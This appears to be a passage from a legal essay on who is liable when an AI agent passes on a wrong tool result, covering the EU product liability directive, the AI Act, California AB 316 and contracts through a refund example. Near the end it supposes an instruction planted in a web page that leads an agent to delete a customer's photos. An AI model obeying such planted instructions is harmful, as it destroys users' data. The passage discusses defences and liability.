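Product liability law lets an injured person claim from a product's maker without proving that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the European Union's new rules, which each member state has to write into its own law. They apply to products that reach the market or first come into use after 8 December 2026. (The date was 9 December until a correction in May 2026.) The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products. An update that substantially changes an older AI system can bring it under the new rules.

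The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly makes software a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book, for example.

This distinction is hard to apply to tool results. The airline's page is information, and the program that misread it is software, but the sentence "refunds within 90 days" is both program output and information. A claimant would say the program malfunctioned, while its maker would say the complaint is about content. The directive does not directly settle which view is correct, so the courts will probably have to decide.

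If a court accepts that the software was at fault, the six parties in the refund example might stand as follows.

| Party | Probable position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Airline | Supplied information, which is not a product |
| Tool provider | Maker of a component |
| Maker of the summarising model | Maker of a component inside the tool |
| Maker of the agent's model | Maker of a component |
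| Framework author | Maker of a component, unless the open-source exception applies |
| Travel company | Manufacturer of the finished assistant |

The travel company is probably a manufacturer even if it wrote none of the code, because the term includes anyone who has a product made and markets it under their own name. The directive does not apply to services as such, so the company might argue that the assistant is only part of a travel service. But the directive does cover a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The Parliament and Council give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system, and a web tool that supplies an assistant with current refund terms seems similar.

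A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it built in the component or agreed to let someone else do so. The travel company chose the web tool, so it would be liable for the tool's defects. The Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer does not agree merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. The maker of an application that supports the Model Context Protocol would therefore probably not be liable for every server that users install. An injured user would have to claim from the server's provider instead.

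The component's maker is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions it received from that product's maker. For example, if the web tool offered both the full text of a page and a summary, and the travel company chose summaries because they cost less, the tool provider could blame the travel company's design.

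A manufacturer can agree not to seek to recover compensation from a software supplier whose staff and turnover are small enough for it to count as a small enterprise. The injured person can still claim from both the manufacturer and the supplier.

### The open-source exception

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Contributing to such software or posting it in a public repository does not by itself make a programmer liable. If a company builds the software into a commercial product, the company, not the programmer, is liable for any defects.

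The exception depends on both the software's licence and how someone supplies it. If the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data and uses it for more than improving the software's security and compatibility, the directive applies. Many agent frameworks and MCP servers come from companies that give the code away and earn money from related services. It is less clear whether those companies are acting commercially when they publish the code, and the answer could decide whether the framework author in the refund example is liable.

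### Proving a defect

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so an AI product could still be defective even if it displays "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window.

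Few customers could show which of several models introduced an error. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including by compiling documents that did not exist before. A court also presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
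- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. One example is a legal duty to keep logs.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

A court also presumes that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The Parliament and Council specify that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

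A defendant has to disclose only evidence it still has. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but Claude Code deletes its subagents' transcripts after 30 days by default. A company that deletes its logs early may have nothing to disclose. Unless another law required the company to keep the logs, it is uncertain whether a court would hold the deletion against it. Deleting them could also harm the company, because it would have less evidence to rebut a presumption or recover money from a supplier.

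### Which losses count

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property used only for work, or data used even partly for work. Only individuals can claim, not companies.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the customer who lost her fare has no claim under it, even if she can prove that the summariser misread the page. She would have to rely on her own country's contract, negligence or consumer protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

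Other wrong tool results could lead to a claim. A health assistant might pass on the wrong dose from a misread page, and the patient might become ill. An agent might delete someone's only copies of their family photos because a tool wrongly reported that a backup existed. If the owner had been able to download the photos again for free, there might be no material loss to compensate.

In these cases, contract terms can't limit what the injured person receives. A supplier can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. A company whose summariser misread a page would struggle to prove this, because suppliers warn in their own documentation that such tools lose information.

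### Written terms under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives suppliers duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to make a written agreement. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the law. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes this as a general rule of cooperation that covers input suppliers as well as the operators of high-risk systems.

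Many systems that sort job applications are high-risk. The travel company's assistant probably isn't, because it only answers questions about flights. If it were, a useful agreement would state that a small model writes the web tool's summaries, how often that model has misread pages in tests, and how to get the original text. The Model Context Protocol has no standard field for any of this, so the deployer might first learn it from a contract.

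The rule does not apply to suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exception does not cover general-purpose AI models, even those published under such a licence. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 89* encourages open-source developers to provide standard documentation voluntarily. The AI Act exception depends on the licence, whereas under the liability directive it also matters whether the supply was commercial. A company that publishes a tool to promote its paid products might therefore need no written agreement under the AI Act but still be liable for injuries under the directive.

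A company can become the new provider of a high-risk AI system, for example by changing the purpose of an existing system. Under an amendment from July 2026, the original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

The same amendments delayed most of the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the chapter that contains Article 25. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

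Article 25 does not entitle a customer to compensation or set how the companies share the cost of an error. It may affect a lawsuit mainly by creating documents that show what each company knew.

### California and Singapore

California's AB 316 rules out an argument close to the one Rivers read into Air Canada's case. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

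The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that without the law, everyone involved might avoid paying for harm by saying the machine acted independently. Courts often ask whether a defendant could foresee the harm and deserves blame for it, and both are hard to judge when a system behaves in ways its developers and deployers could not predict.

AB 316 removes only this argument. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the loss or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a defendant may also present evidence that another person or company was partly at fault. In the refund example, neither the travel company nor the makers of the models could blame the AI's autonomy, but each could still blame the others. The travel company would probably have trouble calling the error unforeseeable, given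 the warnings in suppliers' documentation. It could more easily argue that the tool provider should pay part of the damages.

Singapore has chosen guidance instead of legislation. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework in January that recommends technical and other measures to organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added best practices and case studies on third-party agents, multi-agent systems, and people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

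The framework begins with assessing and limiting an agent's risks, which is first the deployer's job. At this stage, a travel company might decide that its assistant should link to an airline's refund terms and never restate them. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes the framework as a set of guidelines, so a customer could not sue a company merely for ignoring it. A court might still consult it when deciding what a careful company would have done. Any division of duties between a model maker, tool provider and deployer binds them only if they put it in their contracts.

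### What contracts can shift

Contracts largely determine whether the deployer can recover a financial loss such as the lost fare. A tool provider could promise a certain level of accuracy and agree to pay for errors beyond what that level allows. Software suppliers more often promise little about accuracy and cap what they will pay, for example at the fees the customer paid in the past year.

Suppose the travel company paid $500 for the web tool last year, and the tool's mistake misled 40 customers who each lost a $300 fare, for a total of $12,000. If the travel company compensates all of them and the contract caps the tool provider's liability at $500, the travel company bears the other $11,500. The tool provider would face the same problem if it tried to recover its $500 from the company behind the small model.

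A deployer can also limit its liability to customers, as far as consumer law allows. Rivers rejected Air Canada's contract defence because the airline had not submitted the terms, and the result might have been different if it had.

The written terms can also cover evidence. A travel company could require its tool provider to keep each fetched page with its summary for several years, and to sign receipts that outsiders can check. The AI Act allows for voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers to high-risk systems, and it would be sensible to include evidence requirements like these.

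### Three versions of the refund example

The customer's chance of recovering her fare depends on where the 90 came from. The table assumes a negligence claim under law like that applied in *Moffatt*. The entries are estimates, because none of the cases described here involved these facts.

| What happened | Claim against the airline | Claim against the tool provider | Claim against the travel company |
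|---|---|---|---|
| The airline published the wrong limit | Fairly strong | Very weak | Uncertain |
| The summariser misread the page | None | Weak | Fairly strong |
| A stranger altered the page | Depends on the airline's security | Very weak | Uncertain |

**The page was wrong.** Suppose the airline's terms allow 30 days, but an employee typed 90 on the website. The web tool and the assistant both repeated the page accurately. By Rivers's reasoning, the airline is responsible for its own website. But the customer never opened the page, so a court would have to decide whether she can rely on a statement that reached her through another company's software. The travel company has a good argument that it was careful, because a human employee would have checked the same page. It could still lose if a court took literally the idea that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

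**The summariser misread the page.** This version is the closest to *Moffatt*. The correct limit was on the airline's page, but the customer had no more reason to check it than Moffatt did. The travel company could point out that it controlled neither the page nor the summariser, whereas Air Canada controlled both its chatbot and the correct page. But the travel company chose a tool that returned a summary without the original sentence. The tool provider made the mistake, but it never dealt with the customer, and common-law courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in that situation. The customer's practical remedy is to claim from the travel company, which may then be able to recover the money from the tool provider under their contract.

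**A stranger altered the page.** The stranger is the obvious person to blame but may be impossible to find. If the stranger only changed 30 to 90, every program worked as intended, and the main question is whether the airline took reasonable care to secure its website.

The issues would be different if the stranger had planted an instruction in the page that made a personal travel agent delete the customer's holiday photos. The customer would have lost data, which the EU directive covers. If the product was defective, a third party's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability under the directive, and the Parliament and Council specifically mention third parties who exploit a security weakness.

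She would still have to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The agent's maker might reply that every current model follows some planted instructions. She could answer that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES would have blocked the deletion, although the directive does not treat a product as defective just because a better one exists. Courts have not yet decided how much resistance to prompt injection that standard requires.

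### Who should bear the cost

Schneier on Security compares models with employees to argue that the deployer should be liable. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for inaccuracies in them, so it should also be liable if it uses a model to write them. Otherwise, a company could reduce its legal responsibilities by replacing its staff with software.

There are practical reasons to agree. The customer has a relationship with the travel company but has probably never heard of the tool provider. She also can't see the logs that might show which of the six parties introduced the error. The travel company decides whether the assistant may answer questions about refunds and whether it shows its source. If the company has to pay for wrong answers, it has a reason to choose a tool that returns the airline's exact words.

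The comparison with employees is weaker when the summariser belongs to another company. An employer can watch a writer work and read the same page, but the travel company receives one sentence and may not know that a model wrote it.

The main argument for making the tool provider pay is that it can prevent the error most cheaply. A simple check inside the web tool that compares each summary with its page would protect every deployer that uses the tool. If only deployers pay, thousands of companies might each build a similar check. The tool provider might also never find out how often its summaries are wrong, because complaints would go to the deployers.

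A tool provider would object that it can't predict what its customers will do with a summary. It might charge a fraction of a cent to read a page, and the summary could affect a refund, a medical dose or the purchase of a company. If it were liable for all the consequences, it would have to charge everyone for the riskiest uses or prohibit those uses. Volunteers might stop publishing free tools, which helps to explain the open-source exceptions in both EU laws. The error may also be partly the deployer's fault, for example if its agent sent the web tool a vague question.

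As a compromise, the deployer could compensate the customer and then recover the money from whoever caused the error. The EU directive takes a similar approach to injury and loss of data, although it also lets the person harmed claim from the component's maker. Extending this approach to financial losses would spare the customer from investigating the supply chain and give the tool provider a reason to improve its summaries.

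Recovery would work only if the deployer's contracts allowed it and someone had kept the right records. If the airline had since changed its refund page and the web tool had discarded its copy of the page after summarising it, the travel company could not prove whether the airline published the wrong limit or the small model misread the right one, and would probably have to bear the loss.
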